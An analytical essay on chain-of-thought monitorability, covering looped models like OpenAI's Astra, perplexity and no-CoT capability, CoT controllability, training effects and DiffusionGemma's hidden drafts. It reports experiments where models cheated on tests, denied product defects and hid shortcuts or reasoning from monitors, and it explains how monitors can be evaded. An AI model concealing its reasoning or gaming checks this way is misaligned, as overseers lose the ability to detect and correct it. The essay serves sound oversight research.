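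The statement in the system card concerns only control over the text. Extra depth should most directly improve the ability to work without text, and OpenAI also reports that the two abilities have risen together. Its main explanation for the decline is that Astra writes less because it needs to write less, which is what we would expect if looping had contributed. OpenAI may well have evidence that looping contributed little, but these results don't provide it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

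Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, gives three reasons for the longer decline in monitorability:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI avoids supervising the reasoning itself, but it has to supervise many of these interactions, so the two are harder to keep apart.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
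- Better pretraining makes models more capable even when they don't write out any reasoning.

The first is a cause unrelated to looping. The second mostly restates the rise in controllability. The third overlaps with architecture, because developers adopt a new architecture partly to get better results from pretraining. Two models could show the same improvement, one because it had more data and the other because it ran its layers twice, and both would fit Pachocki's description.

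The decline in monitorability probably had several causes, and I can't confidently estimate looping's share from this evidence. Sol was already better than GPT-5.5 at controlling its reasoning, and the trend toward doing more without written reasoning also began before Astra.

### A setting that OpenAI could change

The stronger objection to looping is about later models, because a developer may be able to raise the loop count after training. Pachocki's statement describes the depth of OpenAI's models in September 2026 and sets no limit for future ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Pachocki that a competitor might also go further than OpenAI, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical terms.

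Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far Astra's loop count could usefully rise. Results from small looped models suggest that a sudden jump to hundreds of loops is unlikely, but nobody has published such tests on a model of Astra's size.

OpenAI says it will not accept further declines in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit, so a competitor couldn't tell how many loops OpenAI would consider too many, and OpenAI could make its models considerably deeper without breaking this commitment.

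### What Astra still has to write down

Astra leaves its chain of thought empty more often, but it still produces text and does the hard part of long tasks there. OpenAI gave Astra problems that it could solve only with written reasoning and found no sign that it could hide that reasoning inside unrelated text. The second requirement therefore still holds for these tasks, but it holds for fewer tasks than it did for Sol. If AISI's figures are right, Astra can usually solve maths problems that take a person 15 minutes without any written reasoning, and Sol usually could not.

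This boundary protects less than it seems to, because a task may require a long chain of thought without requiring the model to write down the part that a monitor is looking for. For example, a model could write out a lot of genuine debugging without disclosing one short decision about which bug to leave in place.

There is no public evidence that Astra meets the third requirement, that people can translate whatever the model doesn't write. OpenAI's monitors read text and actions, and the company says it is still investigating monitors that read the network's activations. The readable loops in Huginn and Ouro give some reason for hope, but a lens that works on those models may not work on Astra.

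### What would separate the causes

To work out how much of the decline came from looping, outsiders would need to know:

- how many layers Astra and Sol run per token, counting repeats, by the same method;
- how many loops Astra used in training and how many it uses now;
- whether Astra's loops share stored keys and values, which could let its hidden depth grow with the length of the text;
- how well a version of Astra without loops, but with the same training data and computation, does without written reasoning.

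The last would be the most informative. Suppose the version without loops had a no-CoT time horizon of 15 minutes. Other changes would then account for the increase from Sol's 3.6 minutes to 15, a factor of 4.2, and looping would account for the increase from 15 to Astra's 30.9, a factor of 2.1. If the version without loops reached 30 minutes, looping would have contributed almost nothing. OpenAI would also have to run its monitorability tests on both versions, because a longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into a lower monitorability score.

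Testing one model at several loop counts would take less compute, but the results could be misleading. A model always trained with three loops might do badly with one simply because it wasn't trained to use one, which would make looping look more important than it was.

Outsiders also have limited access to Astra's reasoning. Users see summaries of its chain of thought, and AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Without the full text, an outside group can measure how often Astra succeeds but not how much of its work appears in the chain of thought.

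GPT-6.2 Astra, released with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), replaced the September model as the company's flagship in November. If the two versions have the same architecture, comparing them could help separate the causes, because any change in monitorability would have to come from training or from how OpenAI runs the model. If OpenAI also changed the number of loops, the comparison would have the same problem as the one between Astra and Sol.

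## OpenAI's study of how training and architecture affect monitoring

In November 2026, two months after Astra's release, OpenAI published a broader study of what makes models harder to monitor. The researchers, who included Pachocki and Korbak, studied the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, meaning training text that other models wrote. They measured two proxies for monitorability:

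- No-CoT capability, or what a model can do without written reasoning, indicates how often it needs to write at all.
- CoT controllability indicates whether the model could keep something out of the text.

Lower perplexity, which means a model predicts text better, improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as it scales toward more intelligent systems.

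Only one of these four causes is architectural. Even if a developer keeps an ordinary transformer that has the same number of layers and writes a word after every pass, the other three causes could make its text much less useful to a monitor.

### Why better prediction means less writing

Perplexity comes from the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text. For a text of N tokens,

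log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given everything before it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is log 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

A model that predicts text better can do more reasoning without writing it out, because human text leaves out many steps. A textbook gives an equation and then its solution, and a programmer types the right constant without recording how they found it. To predict the solution or the constant well, a model has to work it out in its hidden states.

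Suppose a page gives the result of a multiplication without the working. A model that can't do the multiplication might spread its probability evenly over ten digits, so the right one gets 0.1 and adds 2.30 to the loss. A model that can do it gives the right digit 0.99 and adds only 0.01. If one token in a hundred is like this, the second model's log-perplexity is lower by

0.01 × (2.30 − 0.01) ≈ 0.023

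That small number is about a year's progress at the rate before February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Some of this improvement may not come from silent reasoning, since a model also predicts better when it knows more facts or has learned a programmer's habits. OpenAI measured all of these models on the same text from its own codebase, but their training data differed, so newer models may have learned from more code that resembles that text.

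In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous blogger draganover (2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. The link makes sense, but newer models tend to have lower perplexity and also be better trained in other ways, so a correlation across models can't show how much perplexity contributes by itself. Draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexities relate to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

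Publishing both numbers would also help answer the open question about Astra's architecture. If Astra can do much more without writing out its reasoning than its perplexity predicts, looping becomes a more likely explanation. If Astra fits the same trend as earlier models, looping might still have contributed by lowering its perplexity.

Perplexity is harder to compare between different companies' models, because it depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a shared metric for safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Companies would have to agree on a common text and correct for differences in tokenization.

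A standard that forbids continuous thoughts could hardly also forbid lower perplexity, because lowering perplexity is the objective of pretraining. Developers who want to keep long reasoning in the text will have to expect this pressure to continue.

### How long a task can a model do silently?

To estimate a no-CoT time horizon, researchers usually time people on a range of tasks, record how often the model succeeds at each, and fit a curve such as

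P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon (the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success declines as t increases.

The horizon is not a sharp boundary. With β = 1 and a horizon of 30 minutes, a model would solve 91% of three-minute tasks and a third of one-hour tasks without writing, so monitoring cannot rely on every one-hour task forcing the model to write.

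In 2025, models were quite weak at looking up and adding several values without writing out their reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models a number of keys, asked for the sum of the corresponding values, and measured the largest number of keys at which they were right at least 80% of the time. When they had to answer directly, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all fell below 80% with more than six keys. Kimi K2 has over a trillion parameters, so size alone had not solved the problem. Written reasoning raised the limit significantly.

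The theory of shallow circuits can't explain a limit that low, because adding numbers is easy to do in parallel. The models had enough layers but had not learned to use them to add in parallel. Training can therefore extend silent reasoning a long way before the architecture limits it, as the jump AISI measured from Sol to Astra suggests.

The estimate that horizons in open models double with roughly every 1.3-fold increase in layers comes from Gould and colleagues at Redwood Research, who published it in June 2026. Written as a formula, it is

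horizon ∝ layers^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ layers^2.6

The deeper models also differed in other ways. Gemma 3 4B, for example, has 1.3 times as many layers as the 1B version, but also about four times as many parameters. If depth grows with the fourth root of active parameters, as Sheffield and colleagues found, a 1.3-fold increase in depth typically comes with

1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9

times as many active parameters. Deeper models also tend to be newer. At 22% a year, depth takes about 16 months to grow 1.3-fold, and in that time developers also improve their data and training methods.

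To isolate the effect of depth, researchers would have to train deep, narrow models and shallow, wide ones with the same data, number of parameters and amount of computation. They would need to test repeated layers separately, because increasing Huginn's loops from 32 to 256 did not improve its ability to answer maths problems directly, whereas the formula would predict an enormous gain.

### Control over the reasoning

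The best evidence that models would struggle to hide things in their reasoning comes from CoT-Control, a March 2026 OpenAI controllability test with over 13,000 tasks. Thirteen reasoning models followed between 0.1% and 15.4% of its instructions about their reasoning. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, then kept breaking it.

Putting pressure on the models made little difference to their scores. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly. Automatically optimised prompts raised scores on the instructions they were optimised for, but the gains transferred poorly to new types of instruction, such as being told to leave out the spaces between words.

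Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning reduced that control. Reinforcement learning also reduced it in the one training run that OpenAI describes, where the control score of OLMo-3-7B, a small maths model, fell more than tenfold. On this evidence, the training that makes reasoning models capable would also keep them from manipulating their reasoning.

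That no longer holds for frontier models. Astra followed most such instructions in moderately long chains of thought, and its control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's November study also lists reinforcement learning as a factor that can increase control.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the OLMo model was rewarded only for right answers to maths problems. That reward doesn't reinforce following an instruction about lowercase letters, so the model may stop doing it. Frontier models are trained on a much wider range of tasks, including ones that require them to follow instructions and write for different readers. Some of that skill would plausibly carry over to the reasoning, since the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. Training on model-generated data could have a similar effect if the data includes reasoning that follows instructions,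 because the model would learn directly from those examples.

OpenAI had warned in March that it didn't understand why control was low or whether it would stay low. The company described the test as an early warning, and by that standard the test worked.

### Losing information without changing the architecture

Developers can damage a chain of thought most directly by rewarding or punishing its contents. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor detected plans to cheat in its chain of thought helped at first. With more optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it there.

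Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would look like progress to anyone reading the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could then have caught at most 63.6% of them, down from 88.8%.

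OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. How much a penalty on the chain of thought reduces monitorability probably depends on how strong the penalty is, how long it lasts and whether the model gains anything by continuing the penalised behaviour in secret.

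Rewarding only the final output is safer, but it doesn't fully protect the reasoning. A common form of reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction

E[R(o) × (∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(o | x, z))]

where x is the prompt, z is the reasoning, o is the output, R(o) is the reward and π is the probability the model assigns. The reward depends only on the output, but the first term still makes the reasoning that came before a rewarded output more likely.

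*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training a model against an output monitor can make its reasoning less revealing. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, since each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning. For example, suppose a model rigs a program to pass its tests. An output monitor may easily recognise the trick in the code if the model first writes "I'll hard-code the expected values". The same trick may be harder to spot, and so earn the reward, if the model first writes "I'll handle the common cases". The paper proposes a countermeasure for each mechanism.

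Training on documents alone can also teach a model to conceal its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an experiment in which an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, played a customer-support agent. Researchers first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that taught it to hide product defects, then on documents describing a chain-of-thought monitor and the threat of shutdown if it detected the hiding. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and training did not reward or penalize the chain of thought. Afterwards, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about a defective product, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 39.5% of these denials.

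Training a model to reason more briefly, even just to save money, can remove information that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning while still getting the right answer. After 200 training steps, its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale that combines coverage and legibility. The loss was modest, but nothing in the reward prevented it from growing, because the reward favored dropping steps that only a monitor needs.

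None of these changes affects NLS depth, which leaves out the quality of the text by design.

### Reasoning that a weaker reader can't follow

Whether reasoning is legible also depends on who reads it. Researchers usually ask people or a strong AI model whether they can follow it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that this may be a poor guide when legibility matters most, which is when the reader is weaker or cheaper than the model whose reasoning it reads.

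Reasoning can make sense line by line and still leave out steps that only a strong model can fill in. When multiplying 62 by 79, a model might write "9 × 62 = 558, so 4,898". Both numbers are correct, but the reader has to work out the missing 4,340. A strong reader will do that easily and might rate the text as perfectly clear, while a weaker one can't tell whether the model calculated the total or guessed it.

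A strong judge may also solve the problem independently and credit the text with the judge's own work. A better test would give a weaker model part of the reasoning and measure how much this helps it continue or check the argument, compared with having only the question. Scores above 95%, like those Emmons and colleagues reported, may therefore be less informative about future monitoring than they seem, because developers often want cheap monitors that can read everything a stronger model writes.

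### Training for informative reasoning

Training may be able to restore information to a chain of thought as well as remove it. Anwar and colleagues add a final training stage that rewards the model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This stage needs no examples of bad behaviour. It also uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback about how to evade a particular one.

For each prompt, the model produces n chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain i is

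rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × log [ π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) / ((1/n) × Σ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ)) ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of output i and the sum runs over all n chains. The fraction compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after all the chains. Suppose there are two chains, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after the first chain and 0.2 after the second. The average is 0.5, so before dividing by length the reward is log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47. If both chains gave the output a probability of 0.5, the reward would be zero, because reading the first chain would tell nobody anything about which output was coming.

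The method estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt. To improve the least informative chains of thought, it stops rewarding further improvement in the most informative quarter.

A model could earn the same reward by reasoning in a private code, so Anwar and colleagues also penalise it if the same prompt and reasoning start leading to different outputs than before. If "good" came to mean "bad", the outputs that follow "good" would change, and the penalty would rise. The penalty only protects the meanings the model started with, so it wouldn't remove a code that was already there.

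The researchers applied the method to the customer-support model and to a small programming model they had trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. In the table, a programming run counts as cheating if it passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Programming runs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating runs that the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% |
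| Other programming runs that it flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Product defects that the support model denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor flagged | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of programming runs to 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of conversations about defects to 2%. The monitor's g-mean² on the programming task rose from about 0.01 to 0.36. Without the penalty for changed meanings, it reached about 0.44, but the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of other runs, and the model properly solved only 20.7% of the problems, compared with 48.6% with the penalty.

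Much of the improvement came from better behaviour. In the programming test, the model mostly switched to reasoning that had always led it to correct code, so the fall in undetected cheating overstates how much the monitor's detection improved. Longer reasoning did not explain the improvement, since the monitor still flagged only 3.9% of the cheating by a model rewarded only for writing just as much.

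The method worked less well on the compressed model. On GPQA-Diamond, it recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On maths competition problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability, and simply rewarding length worked about as well.

The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy (50% is chance) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the chains of thought became shorter. There is weaker evidence that the reasoning had more influence on the answer. On Scruples, when a cue pushed the model toward one answer, the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the margins of error overlap heavily.

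The earlier paper *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract it. The method can't make a model need its written reasoning again. It strengthens the tendency to write informatively, but nobody has tested whether that tendency survives further training or persists when a model is trying to evade its monitor. Anwar and colleagues mention Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can leave things out when told to.

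### How well do the proxies predict monitorability?

No-CoT capability sets something like a ceiling on what a model could hide by staying silent. How much it actually hides also depends on its habits:

share left out = share it could do silently × share of those it leaves out

Suppose a model can do 60% of the harmful tasks that worry a developer without writing out its reasoning, and actually omits the reasoning in 10% of those cases. The reader would then miss 6% of the tasks. If better pretraining raises the 60% to 90%, the share missed rises only to 9%. If instead a careless penalty raises the 10% to 50%, the share missed rises to 30% with no change in capability. The proxy would reflect only the first change, although the second is more damaging.

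Dhoot and Hao found low rates of concealment, which suggests that real models leave much of this room unused. So a longer time horizon mostly means that monitoring depends more on the models' habits, which training can change quickly.

Controllability has different weaknesses. Writing a calculation in alternating capitals takes a lot of control but hides nothing. The model in Google's accidental experiment left out shortcuts without being told to, so a test based on instructions might have shown no change. OpenAI acknowledged in March that the ideal test would use models that pursue bad goals on their own, and that low controllability does not guarantee high monitorability.

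Sol and Astra fit the expected pattern, since both proxies rose and monitorability fell. But they are only one pair of models, and Astra's shorter reasoning accounts for much of the drop. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports a wider trend: many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening in the frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute tests before release, some faster than the institute expected.

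Researchers could test the first proxy more directly by comparing tasks within a single model. They would measure how often the model solves each task without writing out its reasoning, then let it reason normally and record how often a monitor misses the target behaviour. If the misses cluster on tasks the model can solve without written reasoning, no-CoT capability is a useful warning. If they are spread evenly, developers should pay more attention to what training has taught the model to leave out. Using one model would rule out differences in age, size and data as explanations, but researchers would still need to match the tasks for difficulty and for how clearly the bad behaviour shows.

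## DiffusionGemma: drafting all the words at once, with hidden states alongside

An ordinary language model writes from left to right and can't change a token once it has written it. A text diffusion model drafts a whole block of words at once and then revises it over several steps. Google released an open model of this kind, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026, and researchers at Google DeepMind studied how much of its reasoning people can still follow.

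The main attraction of DiffusionGemma is speed. When an ordinary model serves a single user, the hardware spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and it has to load them again for every token. DiffusionGemma works on 256 tokens each time. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) compares it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model that Google fine-tuned to make it. The first three rows show accuracy in per cent on competition maths, science questions and programming:

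| Measurement | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma writing left to right | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

DiffusionGemma is almost five times as fast as Gemma, even when Gemma uses a common method of predicting several tokens ahead, but it is clearly less accurate on hard problems. Its speed advantage also fades when a company serves more than about 32 requests at once, so large providers have less reason to switch than people who run a model for themselves.

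### From random words to finished text

The block of 256 positions is called a canvas. Many text diffusion models start with a canvas of blanks and fill them in. The drawback, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, is that a word stays fixed once it has replaced a blank, even if later words make it wrong. DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens instead and can change any of them at any step. To train it, Google replaced a varying share of the tokens in ordinary text with random ones and had the model predict the originals.

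When DiffusionGemma answers a question, it reads the prompt once and then repeats these steps:

1. It runs one forward pass over the canvas and gives every possible token a probability at each position. Each position can use information from all the others, including later ones.
2. It samples a token at each position and keeps those it is most certain about, up to a limit on their total uncertainty.
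3. It fills the remaining positions with new random tokens.

The model stops revising the canvas when it is nearly certain of every token and its best guess has not changed since the previous step. This takes about 12 steps on average, and the standard limit is 48. A token that the model keeps at one step can still change at the next. Once the canvas is finished, the model adds the text to the prompt and starts another canvas.

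### What passes from one draft to the next

Some text diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, pass only words and blanks between steps. Others pass continuous states. Sheffield and colleagues cite Plaid, whose drafts are word embeddings with added noise, and CADD, which passes vectors alongside its tokens. Like CADD, DiffusionGemma passes both tokens and vectors, with 256 tokens on the canvas and a self-conditioning vector for each position. Each vector, like a soft token, is an average of the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities at that position. A small network transforms the vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the canvas token at that position.

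The vectors matter most where the model is unsure. Suppose it gives "8" a probability of 0.5 and "9" a probability of 0.4 at some position. If that is too uncertain to keep, the model puts a random token there, such as "violin", so both guesses remain in the vector but not on the canvas.

A vector can also hold far more bits than a token. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), which builds on DiffusionGemma, reports that its hidden states are 2,816 numbers long. At 16 bits per number, that is 45,056 bits, compared with 18 for a token.

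But DiffusionGemma passes only the finished words to the next canvas, not the vectors, so an unreadable chain of computation ends after at most 48 steps. In Coconut, by contrast, the chain grows with every extra thought.

### Depth with readable and unreadable drafts

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues used DeepMind's automatic calculator to find upper bounds on opaque serial depth for a text of 256,000 tokens.

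| Model | Depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the drafts | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't, with 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The third figure is a worst case, since the model rarely uses 48 steps. The two DiffusionGemma figures are 47 steps apart, so each additional step adds

(608,016 − 23,571) ÷ 47 = 12,435

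With the usual 12 to 16 steps, the depth would be about 160,000 to 210,000, or roughly 8 to 10 times Gemma's.

Gemma's own figure is somewhat inflated because the calculator counts sorting that adds nothing to the model's reasoning. In a mixture-of-experts model, the code sorts tokens by expert to run efficiently and then puts them back in order. Counting the sorting helps explain why the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B is higher than the 13,750 that Engels and colleagues report for Gemma 4 31B, a larger dense model. In their formulas, which leave out the sorting, unreadable drafts multiply the depth by about the number of steps, so 28.6 may be too low for the worst case.

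### Replacing the vectors with a few words

DiffusionGemma is about as deep as Gemma if people can read its self-conditioning vectors, and many times deeper if they can't. These vectors are easier to translate than Coconut's thoughts because the model builds each one from a list of word probabilities. A reader can see the top of that list with the logit lens, but it is unclear whether the rest of the list matters.

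Engels and colleagues tested this by removing most of the list while the model worked. In one version, they kept the eight most likely tokens at each position, and in the other, every token with a probability of at least 0.03 (at most 33 tokens). They divided the remaining probability equally among all the other tokens, so it could no longer carry a message. In both versions, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, competition maths and science.

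Stricter cuts lowered DiffusionGemma's scores. The forum post *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* traces much of this loss to the model getting stuck and repeating one token. With the maximum number of steps doubled to 96, more random sampling and fewer uncertain tokens kept at each step, the model largely maintained its accuracy when each vector kept only its most likely token. The earlier loss seems to have come mostly from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation, not from removing reasoning it needed.

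A complete list of words could still be meaningless to a reader, so Engels and colleagues compared the drafts with the final text for 800 prompts from real users. They counted a draft token as explained if it matched a final token no more than ten positions away, or was one of the 50 tokens closest in meaning to such a token. Even at the first steps, more than 85% of tokens with a probability above 0.03 were explained. Many of the eight most likely tokens at each position were unexplained, especially late in the process, when the model was nearly certain of one token and the other seven were mostly noise. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of this noise carried hidden reasoning.

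This test is fairly generous because it accepts a match with any of up to about a thousand tokens (up to 21 positions, with 50 neighbours each), which will often include common words such as "the". The tokens it explains are also the ones that tell a monitor little beyond the final text. If the model did any hidden reasoning in words, it would be more likely to show up among the unexplained tokens.

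The forum post describes two cases where the vectors did affect the result. In the first, the model had to write a letter, then the letter three places after it in the alphabet. It normally wrote G and J. The experimenters raised the probability of H at the first position but left G as the most likely letter. One step later, the model's answer at the second position changed from J to K, which is three places after H. The model could also respond to several added letters at once more often than chance would predict, but nothing similar happened with multiplication.

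In the second case, the model had to write a palindrome made of whole words. Its early drafts read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", but the probability of "All for one and one for all" grew until that sentence replaced the first. Removing the second sentence from the vectors could prevent the switch. Both sentences were in plain English, and someone reading the full list of possible words would have seen the switch coming, while someone reading only the most likely words would have missed the alternative until it appeared in the draft.

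### Monitoring the finished text

Engels and colleagues also ran OpenAI's public monitorability tests. The monitor read each model's chain of thought and final answer, and its g-mean² scores were similar for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma wrote less in every test, and writing less normally makes a model harder to monitor, so the comparison may slightly understate how monitorable its text is.

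Only six of the 12 public tests allowed a comparison, so the result covers less than it seems to. In five of the other six, at least one model barely reacted to the planted hint or other change. The sixth excluded test checks whether a model lies about having completed a task after the researchers remove an image it needs, and DiffusionGemma never lied. The six usable tests concern hints, a user's opinion and the theorems needed to solve a problem, so they provide little evidence of how well a monitor would catch serious misbehaviour.

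The tests also involve answers that fill many canvases. On GPQA Diamond, DiffusionGemma writes 5,647 tokens on average, about 22 canvases, and it can carry reasoning from one canvas to the next only in finished words. Monitoring could work well for such answers even if the reasoning within each canvas were completely hidden. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a loss of monitorability within single canvases, and that future models may have canvases large enough for a complex argument.

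### Readable drafts that don't explain each other

Reading every draft doesn't necessarily show how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues call the first ability variable transparency and the second algorithmic transparency. They asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. Its drafts developed like this:

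| Step | Most likely answer | State of the draft |
|---:|---|---|
| 3 | A one-digit number or 12, about equally likely | The model hasn't settled where the later words go |
| 4 | 9, with moderate confidence | The reasoning is unfinished |
| 7 | 8, with high confidence | The reasoning includes the square roots of 400 and 800 |

Every entry is easy to read. The right answer is 8, from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784, and including 400 would give 9. The model may have counted 400 at first, then excluded it after working out the square roots. But it might also have worked out the 8 in its hidden states and filled in reasoning to match, or the 9 might have been a rough guess. The drafts show that the answer changed while the reasoning was taking shape, but not which caused the other.

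In an ordinary chain of thought, word order rules out some of these explanations. If the square roots come before the answer, the answer can't have influenced them except as a guess the model had already formed internally. On a canvas, the square roots and the answer can influence each other at every step.

One way to test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* did this with arithmetic, counting and trick questions, replacing part of the reasoning with random tokens at every step. On easier problems, the answer tended to settle before the reasoning did and to stay the same despite the damage. On harder ones, it tended to settle later and to depend on the reasoning. This fits the idea that a model has to write out its reasoning when a problem is hard enough. It also means that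 DiffusionGemma writes some of its explanations after it has settled on an answer, and a reader couldn't tell this from the finished text.

Engels and colleagues found several other patterns that an ordinary model can't produce:

- The model can estimate the length of its answer before it knows the words. When they asked for two sentences on photosynthesis, it was almost certain after one step that nothing would come after position 55. The answer took 50 tokens.
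- When it writes code, it often starts with the function's name and main loop, then goes back to add the variables and comments that come earlier.
- It can know that a word such as "bracket" will appear but not where, and it then spreads the word's probability over neighbouring positions.
- It can hold two versions of a passage at once, as it did with the one-digit and two-digit answers. The researchers found this only for spacing, and saw no convincing case of two versions with quite different meanings.

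The most important case for monitoring is when a necessary step disappears. The researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told the model to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In successful runs, the model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that read only the final text would not see the 3. This step is harmless and easy to guess, but a model could in principle use a draft for something more important and then write over it.

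Giving the monitor all the drafts would help, but with 12 steps per canvas, it would have to read about 12 times as much text, even if each draft showed only one word per position. The order in which words settle is also only partly informative. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded this order for 686 prompts and found a partial tendency to work from left to right. But the model typically settled 13 to 26 tokens at a time, and the drafts don't show which of those came first.

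In their summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that although DiffusionGemma's individual states are largely readable, its algorithms are still harder to follow than those of ordinary language models. Opaque serial depth doesn't capture this difference.

### Why DeepMind and Redwood classify it differently

Engels and colleagues conclude that people can largely read the drafts, which would make DiffusionGemma about as deep as Gemma. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research count it as a high-depth model because their rule excludes the self-conditioning vectors, for the same reason it excludes soft tokens. They consider DeepMind's analysis worthwhile but doubt that reading a model's internal states can fully replace a written chain of thought. They also expect this approach to work less well in larger models.

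The two groups disagree more about what to assume of DiffusionGemma's successors than about the model itself. Engels and colleagues say their results depend heavily on how Google designed and trained this model, particularly on building each vector from word embeddings. They warn that a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the vectors much less readable, and they don't consider their argument conclusive. Redwood's rule has to be usable before training, when nobody can run these experiments.

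An adequate translation should include everything the model relies on, use words in their ordinary sense and answer a reader's questions. DeepMind's evidence is strongest for the first requirement, because the model kept its scores when limited to a few words per position. But those scores are averages, and a few words might not be enough in rare cases, or for a model trained to hide something in the other candidate words.

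There is some evidence that the words have their ordinary meanings. Most of them match the final text, and when the experimenters added H, the model treated it as the letter H. A stronger test would replace words in the vectors with synonyms and check whether the model reached the same answer.

The third condition is mostly untested. The monitor in DeepMind's experiments read only the finished text, so its scores can't show whether the drafts would help it answer questions that the text leaves open. Engels and colleagues suggest giving the monitor the most likely words from each step, which might even make a diffusion model easier to monitor than an ordinary one.

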